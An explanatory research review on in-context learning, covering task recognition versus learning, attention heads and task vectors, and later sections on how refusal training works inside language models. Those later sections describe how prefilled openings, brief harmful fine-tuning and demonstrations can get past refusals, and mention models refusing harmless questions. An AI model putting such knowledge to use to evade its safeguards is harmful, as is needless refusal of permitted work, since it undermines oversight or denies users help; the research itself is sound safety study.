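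Fine-tuning on a handful of examples also worked badly. LLaMA 7B labelled 49% of new film reviews correctly after fine-tuning on eight reviews. It took 512 reviews to reach 75%, which is comparable to the model's accuracy with a few demonstrations in its prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may help the model recognise the task and apply what it already knows.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that demonstrations have the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on them, but weaker evidence against learning in general. A model could use a different learning algorithm, or run gradient descent on a small part of its internal computation, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part.

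A later result makes the link to weight changes exact but less informative. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer block reading a prompt with demonstrations gives the same output as it would without them after a particular change to its weights. They can write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. It would hold even if the prompt only helped a model recognise a familiar task, so it cannot show whether the model is recognising a task or learning a new one. The same caution applies to the claim that demonstrations of unwanted behaviour act on a model like harmful fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)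 extends the proof and leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on a task with arbitrary labels. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divided the pairs into "Baz" and "Rud". Given the same examples in the same order, Llama 3 8B reached similar accuracy at a similar speed either way, but its internal representations differed. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had collapsed the inputs into two clusters, one for each label, whereas learning from examples in the prompt preserved much more of the difference between individual inputs.

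### What pretraining has to contain

Garg and colleagues trained their networks on a large number of different functions. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied that number in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their functions had eight weights and slightly noisy outputs, and each prompt held up to 16 examples.

Two ideal strategies served as benchmarks for the trained networks. The first, Bayesian selection from a list of known tasks, averages all the functions from pretraining, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The second, ridge regression, fits a function directly to the examples with a preference for small coefficients, so it needs no list.

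With up to about 64 functions in pretraining, the networks behaved as if they were selecting from the list. They were nearly perfect on familiar functions and poor on new ones. With more functions, they behaved more like ridge regression, and the effect of further training changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, further training on the same functions brought a network closer to selecting from the list. Above it, further training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though selecting from the list would have scored better on the training objective. Networks above the threshold could solve new functions about as well as any method could.

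Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior is spread over all possible functions instead of a finite list. In this setting, recognition and learning therefore differ only in how much the prior covers, and the variety of pretraining tasks determines that. The turning point is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. Larger networks also needed more variety before they stopped relying on the list, presumably because they could memorise more, whereas larger language models seem to make better use of the example pairs.

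The number of demonstrations also matters. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 a biased addition task, in which a made-up symbol stood for the operation and the right answer was always the sum plus one. With no demonstrations, GPT-4 sometimes replied that it could not know what the symbol meant. With more demonstrations, it first moved towards ordinary addition and then learned to add the extra one.

Wang and colleagues also measured the intensity of the competition they report between recognition and learning during pretraining, using how much one ability lost for each gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59, but this is weak evidence from a small set of models. The pattern could look quite different within a single training run, as in MiniCPM-2B, whose in-context learning improved in 78% of the intervals with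 competition. Competition was generally milder in larger Pythia models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room to keep the two abilities separate, but they did not test this directly.

### A test with pictures

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, some models should have one without the other. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, looked for such cases in 11 open models that accept both images and text. The models sorted pictures into four classes, either with the ordinary names or with arbitrary words in their place. Guessing gives 25%. These are the results for four of the models on photographs, first with no demonstrations and then with 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models and 8 for the others:

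| Model | Ordinary names | Arbitrary words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

SmolVLM-2B could name the pictures and mostly kept doing so, but it did not learn the new words. Testing it only with ordinary names would have made it look like a competent in-context learner. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models learned the new words. Qwen2-VL-2B did not, and correct demonstrations halved its accuracy with names it already knew. After a single demonstration, 83% of its answers repeated that demonstration's label.

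Unusually, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, learned the arbitrary words but got worse when shown ordinary names. Four demonstrations with ordinary names lowered its accuracy on the photographs from 88% to 12%, and more demonstrations only partly restored it. With eight demonstrations of the arbitrary words, it and the other three commercial models tested scored between 50% and 89%. A model can evidently learn a new mapping from a prompt without continuing to use an old one well.

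Rostami attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers trained them to follow prompts, and argues that size is not the explanation. The evidence is indirect, since the study did not vary that training while holding everything else fixed. Size also seems to have played some part. Both open models that learned had 7 billion weights, although three others of that size and one with 11 billion did not.

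The samples were small, with 25 questions per condition for most of the open models. On drawings of simple shapes, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 50% with arbitrary words and no demonstrations, although nothing in the prompt indicated which word went with which shape. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but a rise from 32% to 80% is too large to dismiss.

### Learning, or recognising something more abstract

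Pan and colleagues concede that a model could also succeed with arbitrary labels by matching the pattern in the demonstrations to a more general concept from pretraining. Text contains many codes, keys and legends in which a symbol stands for a category. A model that has learned about both sentiment and codes could treat the digits as a code for sentiment, and would then only need to infer which digit stands for which sentiment.

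The demonstrations might need to supply little information for the model to learn a new mapping. Two labels can be matched to two classes in only two ways, and four labels to four classes in 24. Once the model has identified the classes, one correct demonstration settles the two-label case and three settle the four-label case. Accuracy in the experiments grew much more slowly than that, but the model also has to work out whether the code concerns sentiment, subject or length, and it may do so imperfectly. Slow improvement therefore doesn't prove that it is learning.

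Other apparent cases of learning can be interpreted the same way. Reversing sentiment labels amounts to classifying sentiment as usual and then giving the opposite label, and Lin and Lee's operation is addition followed by adding one. A model could assemble either from parts it already has. One could reasonably call this learning, because the combination may be new, or recognition, because the model already has the parts.

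A model's mistakes can help to distinguish task learning from task recognition. In the number task of Confavreux and colleagues, a general method for finding straight boundaries should do about equally well at any angle. But Llama 3 8B did best when the boundary was horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees. The 45-degree case amounts to asking which of the two numbers is larger, a familiar question. When the true boundary lay at 30 or 60 degrees, the model's boundary was shifted towards 45 degrees. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and answered every question with the next label in the pattern, even for inputs that the prompt had labelled otherwise.

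In these results, the model seems to be choosing among familiar procedures. But fine-tuning, which is certainly a kind of learning, also did best at the same three angles, though with a weaker bias towards 45 degrees. Given 200 demonstrations per class, the model could also solve the task with a boundary at 30 degrees, which does not correspond to any everyday comparison of two numbers. The model may start with familiar procedures and move away from them as it sees more demonstrations.

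A better test would look at where improvement stops. A model that can only select among known tasks will stop improving once it has found the one that fits best, while a model that can learn will keep improving with more demonstrations. Researchers could apply this test in the regression experiments because they knew every function from pretraining. Selection would have left Garg and colleagues' network with an error of at least 0.2, but its actual error was several hundred times smaller. For a language model, the equivalent would be to remove a whole family of rules from the pretraining text, train the model, and then demonstrate one of those rules at length. Researchers would also have to remove the parts from which the model could assemble the rule, which is much harder than removing worked examples of it.

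## The attention heads that carry recognition and learning

Researchers cannot easily remove a family of rules from a language model's pretraining, but they can disable parts of the finished model. If recognition and learning are separate processes, disabling some attention heads should damage one and leave the other intact. Yang and colleagues looked for such heads and found two groups that seem to fit. Their work builds on two earlier discoveries, induction heads and task vectors.

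### Induction heads and task vectors

An induction head continues repeated patterns. When a text contains the tokens "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. In small networks, induction heads appeared during training just as the networks became better at using earlier text, and disabling the heads weakened that ability.

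*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) showed that a model can compress its demonstrations into a single "task vector". In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the hidden state at the last arrow can serve as this vector. If a researcher inserts it into a prompt with only "big →", the model tends to answer with the opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes similar vectors built from the outputs of particular attention heads. Those heads attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, and only some of them were induction heads.

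A task vector could simply identify a known task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports this for small networks trained on artificial sequences, where one head's output represented the probability of each training task. These probabilities are the posterior in Xie and colleagues' theory.

It is less clear whether a task vector could carry a complicated new mapping. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector combines the demonstrations and acts like a single representative one. In the gradient-descent formula, a single demonstration (x₁, y₁) gives a prediction for a new input x that is proportional to y₁ × (x₁ · x), so every output is a multiple of y₁. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that adding a task vector can produce only mappings of this type, known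 as rank-one.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured which heads attended to the right continuation. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the outputs in a prompt's demonstrations, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the right answer recovered.

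Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy far more than disabling induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights did about as little damage as disabling random ones. Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion mainly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than accuracy. The two kinds of head are still related. In the Pythia models, several function-vector heads were induction heads early in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse.

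However, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which process failed. Labeling a good review "banana" lowers accuracy as much as labeling it "negative", but a model that answers "negative" has still recognized the task and only chosen the wrong label.

### Two scores for an attention head

Yang and colleagues' scores separate these two failures. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each head adds its output to the hidden state, so multiplying that output by a label's vector shows how much the head directly raises or lowers that label's logit.

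The vectors for the permitted labels span a space, which is a plane if there are two labels. If a is a head's output and P projects onto that space, then

> recognition score = ‖P a‖

The double bars mean length, so the score measures how much of the head's output lies in the label space. The other score measures the push towards the right label:

> learning score = average of a · (u_right − u_wrong) / ‖P a‖

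Here u_right is the vector for the right label, u_wrong is the vector for a wrong label, and the average is taken over all the wrong labels.

Three dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Let "positive" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "negative" the vector (0, 1, 0), and let the third direction belong to an unrelated word. The hidden state starts at (0.3, 0.3, 0.9). Its part in the label plane, (0.3, 0.3, 0), has length 0.42, and the whole vector has length 0.99, so its alignment with the plane is 0.42/0.99, or about 0.43. One head then adds (1, 1, 0), and another adds (0.5, −0.5, 0). If the vocabulary held only these three words, the probabilities would be:

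| Hidden state | Alignment with label plane | "positive" | "negative" | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.43 | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| (1.3, 1.3, 0.9) | 0.90 | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| (1.8, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.91 | 56% | 21% | 23% |

The first addition turns the hidden state towards the label plane and leaves the labels tied. It has a recognition score of 1.41 and a learning score of 0. The second addition hardly changes the hidden state's alignment with the plane but breaks the tie. Its recognition score is 0.71 and its learning score is 1.41, the highest possible in this example.

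The formulas also give an output of (−1, −1, 0), which pushes both labels down, the same recognition score as (1, 1, 0). Halving a head's output halves its recognition score but leaves its learning score unchanged, so a very weak head can rank as a top learning head. This difference may partly explain the low overlap that Yang and colleagues found between their two lists. Testing whether the heads matter requires disabling them.

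### Disabling the heads

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, with eight demonstrations per prompt and seven classification data sets. Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of heads on each list (about 30), then measured accuracy and the share of answers that came from the permitted labels. This share corresponds to P(some label), so accuracy cannot exceed it.

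Removing the top recognition heads reduced the share of answers within the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share within the label set by only about 10%. The model still mostly answered with a permitted label, but it chose the wrong one more often.

The researchers also scrambled the letters of the example texts in the demonstrations. Disabling the learning heads then made little difference, while disabling the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with numbers instead, the pattern reversed.

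The recognition heads were similar across data sets, but the learning heads varied widely. In the Llama models, disabling the recognition heads found on one set of film reviews drove accuracy close to zero on another set of reviews and on two sets of inference questions. The same kind of head hardly mattered when the labels were numbers, so these heads seem to promote familiar label words, and other parts of the model must handle arbitrary ones.

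Disabling induction heads had much the same effect as disabling recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Yang and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it attended strongly to the demonstrations' labels from the end of the prompt. A head that attends to labels will often copy them into its output, so it should score highly on recognition too. Yin and Steinhardt's test with random tokens identifies a narrower kind of copying.

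### Adding the heads' output to a prompt without demonstrations

Yang and colleagues also averaged each top head's output over 50 prompts with demonstrations, summed the averages into a task vector, and added it halfway through the network to a prompt with no demonstrations. In Llama 3 8B, the vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with demonstrations. The vector from the learning heads helped less in that model, but it did as well as the recognition vector in two Qwen models, which already recognised the tasks fairly often without demonstrations.

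The averaging itself favors recognition heads over learning heads. In the three-dimensional example, a learning head would add (0.5, −0.5, 0) for a good review and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for a bad one, which average to zero over equal numbers of each. A recognition head adds (1, 1, 0) in both cases, so its average is also (1, 1, 0).

The result reversed when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. A language model rated each text out of ten for being a review and for having the right sentiment. The vector from the learning heads gave higher ratings than the vectors from the recognition heads or random heads. In Yi-34B, however, adding vectors lowered the ratings below those of the unaltered model. The pattern was similar for human-written book reviews, with sentiments as varied as "captivating" and "anticlimactic".

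Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that open-ended writing has no fixed label set, so success depends more on the mapping from request to text. One of their samples suggests another reason. The model on its own responded to the request with a list of questions about the purpose of the review, but when given the learning heads' vector, it wrote that the film was very entertaining. At least part of the improvement therefore came from writing a review at all, which looks more like recognising the task than learning a mapping.

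### Whether the names fit

Pan and colleagues use "recognition" to include applying what the model learned about the task in pretraining. Yang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean finding the set of permitted labels. They always count choosing the right label as learning, even if the model already knew the mapping from inputs to labels, so the heads they call learning heads may be applying a known mapping.

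The heads' attention patterns are consistent with this. Recognition heads attend to the demonstrations' labels more than other heads do, while learning heads attend mainly to the question. A head that judges the new review's sentiment from pretrained knowledge would also attend mainly to the question.

The order of the layers also casts doubt on the names "recognition" and "learning". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads are around layer 17 on average and the top recognition heads around layer 26. The model starts to favour the right label over the wrong ones well before it ranks the labels above unrelated words. It is unlikely to identify the task after solving it, so the recognition heads probably prepare the label words for output.

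Other heads seem to identify the task earlier. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, a separate group, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), translated the outputs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into words. Some outputs named the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. The heads they list for simple tasks like these are in layers 13 to 18. On average, 73% of these heads responded both to a written instruction and to demonstrations of the same task. Strengthening their outputs fixed some prompts that had failed. With more demonstrations, more of these heads became active and their outputs grew stronger. These heads' behavior is closer to recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense, although it suggests recognition can keep strengthening after the first few demonstrations.

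Some results do support the name "learning heads". Disabling the heads hardly lowered accuracy when the researchers scrambled the demonstrations and left the question readable. If the heads only applied a known mapping to the question, disabling them should still have lowered it. But scrambled text may also stop a model from recognising the task, and if accuracy was already near chance, disabling the heads could not have lowered it much.

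The learning heads also mattered when numbers replaced the labels, as expected if the model was learning an arbitrary code. But "0" always stood for negative and "1" for positive, which matches the bias that Pan and colleagues avoided by reassigning the symbols for every prompt. A more direct test would pair readable reviews with random labels. If disabling the learning heads then removed the remaining accuracy, those heads would have to carry knowledge from pretraining.

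### A circuit for arbitrary labels

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each demonstration's sentence, such as praise or complaint, to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match.

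This process depends on how sentences are paired with labels. When the researchers kept a label but replaced its sentence with one of the opposite class, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one fell by a factor of about 18. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. The heads that retrieve the labels attend to the demonstrations' labels, as Yang and colleagues' recognition heads do, but they carry a mapping that the model could only have got from the prompt. Where a head attends therefore doesn't reliably show whether it serves recognition or learning.

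Gao and Gao also measured how much the demonstrations and the labels' ordinary meanings each influenced the same answers. With ordinary label words, the log-odds in Qwen3-4B favoured the demonstrated rule by 5.40. Swapping the two words, so that their meanings opposed the rule, reduced this to 0.35. Half the sum of these figures, about 2.9, is the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5, is the influence of the words' meanings. The heads that retrieve labels carry the demonstrations' influence, while the influence of the meanings comes mostly from elsewhere in the network.

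Instruction tuning left the circuit largely in place but made both influences roughly 2.5 times as strong, and their ratio hardly changed. In the tuned model, the heads identified in the base model could still carry 79% of the demonstrations' influence by themselves.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, instead locates the type of task in late MLP layers, which process each position separately, and the specific input-output pairs in the hidden state as a whole. Copying late MLP outputs from one prompt to another transferred the type of task, and copying the hidden state transferred the specific answer 62% of the time. But the hidden state already includes the MLP outputs, so these results don't show that the two are separate. Kim also found that no single head mattered much. This is compatible with the other studies, which disabled heads in groups, and Gao and Gao likewise found that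 no single head was necessary.

None of these experiments involved a refusal. In a model that declines to label reviews, the third direction in the worked example could stand for the first word of a refusal. Heads that promote the label words would then raise P(some label), and might end the refusal without the learning heads. But refusal training may give that direction a much larger value, or work through a separate refusal direction that the label words do not affect. If the third coordinate were 5 instead of 0.9, both labels would still be far below it after adding (1, 1, 0), and the model would still refuse.

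## What refusal training changes inside a model

Refusal training could stop a model from labelling reviews in two ways. Suppression makes the model very unlikely to give a label but leaves it able to judge a review. Erasure destroys that ability, so any label the model does give is less likely to be right.

Once demonstrations have stopped the model from refusing, the accuracy of its labels helps to show whether refusal training suppressed the ability or erased it. The training only suppressed the ability if accuracy returns to its level before the training, and erased it if the model is guessing. Accuracy between those levels would point to some of each.

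If labelled reviews in the prompt override refusal training through task recognition, the training must have suppressed the model's rule for labelling reviews rather than erased it. If they work through task learning, enough of them might rebuild the rule even after it was erased. Evidence of suppression therefore fits both accounts, but if the model labels reviews correctly after the rule has been erased, that would count against recognition.

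### Fine-tuning on controlled tasks

Nobody has a full list of the abilities a large language model had before fine-tuning, so it is hard to check what is missing afterwards. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small networks whose abilities they controlled. In the main experiment, they pretrained a network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one. On a string with three a's and seven b's, this shortcut gives four instead of seven.

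Networks with little pretraining practice at counting b's did learn the shortcut. Their answers suggested that they had stopped counting a's, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, could still recover the number of a's, and disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original behaviour. Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin added step a wrapper. Further training on counting a's also restored the behaviour in about 3,000 steps, while a network pretrained to count b's instead took 4,500 steps to learn it. Networks with more pretraining practice at counting b's recovered the behaviour in 100 to 1,000 steps.

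A second test was closer to refusal training. Jain and colleagues trained small models to write simple stories with requested features, such as a twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. In two of the six resulting models, a classifier found twists in only 12% of stories, the same share as in a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, those two models reached 56% and 44%, while the model with no earlier training on twists reached 31%. These percentages seem to rest on very few stories, since nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models to a level that the comparison models never reached.

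Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than how well it performs each task. Jain and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues' results as further evidence that fine-tuning leaves abilities intact. In Xie and colleagues' formula, fine-tuning would then change p(θ | prompt), the weight on each task, and leave p(y | θ, prompt) largely unchanged. Demonstrations also act on these task weights, so task recognition could reverse such a change.

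A wrapper might be harder to reverse with a prompt. A network that always counts a's and adds one would keep adding one after any number of demonstrations, unless the added step depended on the context. Jain and colleagues revived the old abilities by altering the networks, so their results don't show whether a prompt could have done it. Task recognition can override the suppression only if the ability is intact and the suppression responds to context.

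### The first few words of an answer

Trained refusals tend to begin in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. When they made base models start with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in a Gemma base model, depending on the phrase. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

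Refusal training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of trained and base models at each position of ready-made harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

> D = Σ p_trained(token) × ln [p_trained(token) / p_base(token)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and D is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, D is 1.34. If the trained model gives them 50% each and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, D is only 0.005.

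In the Llama and Gemma models, the trained model diverged from the base model much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as more of the harmful answer was already written. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

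"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer because of the data used in training. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the reward hardly ever penalises what the model would write after a different opening.

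*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration after a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the predictions of Olmo 3 7B most at the first two tokens. Making the base model begin its answers with two suitable tokens raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% it reached after reinforcement learning. The base model could already solve many of these problems but seldom began in a way that led to a solution.

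Wang and colleagues also tried different openings for the model's answers to 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording. When the answer opened with an apology, the base model tended to refuse both kinds. It gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests after one affirmative opening, but to only 0.2% after another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. The effect of an opening seems to come from the documents in which it occurs. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of the training data, accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 2.4% to 37.2% for answers that opened with "chicken". This looks much like task recognition, with the opening words as evidence about what kind of text follows.

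A shallow change can still be strong, because "shallow" describes where in the answer the change occurs. If demonstrations had no effect on the opening, even a thousand of them would achieve nothing. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes again at the first tokens. This shows how easily changing the weights can reverse refusal training, but demonstrations don't change the weights.

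Refusal training can also affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of DPO that presents its training data in stages, which lowered the probability of unsafe tokens throughout the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, so even the standard method had some effect well beyond the opening.

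The wording of the training answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that training on refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, so they may decline harmless questions, such as where to shoot a good photo. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer such mistakes and were about equally safe.

### Refusals in base models

Tests have shown that some base models refuse harmful requests, contrary to an earlier statement by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In the LessWrong discussion *base llms refuse too*, a researcher reported that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, although it often produced nonsense. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining text, but Pythia was trained on the Pile, which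 predates ChatGPT. When the prompt began by describing a chat with an AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request without any further training, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

Refusal counts for base models can be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The model wrote Hausa too poorly to produce harmful content. An automated judge rated 96.2% of its refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

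If a base model can already refuse competently, refusal training may mainly raise the prior probability of a behaviour the model already has. Refusing and complying would then both be familiar to the model, and a prompt could in principle favour either one. This fits the recognition account better than the view that training adds refusal to a model that couldn't refuse before.

### From one refusal direction to several

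Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in the hidden states. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

> refusal direction = average state (harmful) − average state (harmless)

Moving the hidden state along this direction made chat models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and moving it the other way made them refuse fewer. In base models, the hidden states also aligned with the direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation.

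Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found a more complicated structure in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent instead of averages. They found several, along with whole cones (wedge-shaped regions) in which every direction had this effect. Perpendicular directions can still influence each other because later layers mix them, so they also applied a stricter test, which required that interfering with one direction leave the other undisturbed. Some directions passed.

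Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar replies, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The directions seem to share a core of internal features and to differ in others that are specific to a style or subject. Joad and colleagues studied only three models, with about 7 to 9 billion weights each.

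The overlap isn't symmetrical. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate safety refusals from matched harmless requests, and it also identified refusals due to missing knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

If different refusals share a core, demonstrations could all act on it. Labelled reviews, for example, could weaken the general tendency to refuse without addressing the reason for a particular refusal. But in all of these experiments, the researchers moved the hidden states directly. The results show what happens if the state moves along a refusal direction, but separate measurements are needed to find out whether demonstrations move it that way.

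### A separate signal for harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues' subtraction mixes harmfulness with refusal, because chat models usually refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, some formatting tokens later.

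In the model's internal representations, harmful requests that it accepted resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. So the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

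Both directions could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Shifting its hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so this direction affected how the model classified the request. Shifting the hidden state along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, which indicates that this direction acted on the reply to the request rather than on the classification.

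A model can therefore comply while its hidden states still encode the request as harmful. Some prompts that got past a model's refusals lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the harmful requests that had succeeded through persuasive wording, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning that reversed a model's refusals barely changed the harmfulness signal.

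The signal can persist after an answer has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into answers already under way. The longer the answer ran, the easier it was to detect harmful content at those tokens. It was much harder to detect at the model's ordinary output tokens, which may be why the signal did so little to stop the answer.

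If demonstrations override a refusal in this way, they only have to weaken the link between the harmfulness signal and the reply, not make a harmful request look harmless. But they could also work in other ways, since *HARC* (2026) confirms that the two directions are separable and reports that attacks can suppress either one. A pointless refusal, such as refusing to label film reviews, may not involve the harmfulness signal at all, because there is no harm to detect. Demonstrations could therefore override it for different reasons than they override a safety refusal.

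### Evidence against pure suppression

If refusal training only suppressed, the trained model would keep the base model's abilities and its way of refusing, with more weight on refusing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests several parts of this account by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

Fine-tuning seems to leave a model's factual knowledge mostly in place. Du and colleagues copied hidden states from true statements into false ones to find where a model stores the relevant facts. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the resulting maps of where facts are stored correlated at about 0.98 or higher between base and fine-tuned models. Hidden states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. These results suggest that fine-tuning added new representations of the facts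 while keeping the old ones usable.

Refusal fits less well. The refusal direction from a fine-tuned model worked in its base model, but the base model's own direction had limited effect in the fine-tuned one. If training had merely amplified the old mechanism, the old direction should have kept working. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result. They checked whether base models already respond along the fine-tuned model's direction, and base models may well do so even if training also adds a new mechanism. A new mechanism would complicate the recognition account, because demonstrations that resemble pretraining text might restore an old task in the model's predictions without switching off a refusal mechanism that pretraining never produced.

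Jain and colleagues' controlled experiments used light fine-tuning, with learning rates at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average. At the higher of these rates, probes recovered less of the original ability in networks that had learned the shortcut. Lambert's caveat about elicitation also applies here, since results from light fine-tuning may not carry over to heavier training.

Preference training can change how a model performs a task as well as how likely the model is to attempt it. In small models trained on artificial text, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that modest supervised fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior over tasks, while DPO also altered the model's predictions within the favoured task. If DPO did the same to a disfavoured task, demonstrations could end the refusals without restoring the original answers.

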